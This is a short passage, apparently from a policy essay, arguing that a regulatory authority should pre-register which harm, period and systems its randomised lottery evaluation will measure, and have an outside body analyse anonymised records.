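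Before the first draw, the authority should publish which harm it will measure, over what period and for which systems. Otherwise officials could choose afterwards among dozens of outcomes, some of which will have improved by chance. In the US workplace lotteries described earlier, the estimated effect was three times as large in a later analysis as in the one the researchers had specified in advance. An outside body should do the calculation, using the authority's records with the operators' names removed, because an agency whose budget depends on the results is badly placed to judge them.
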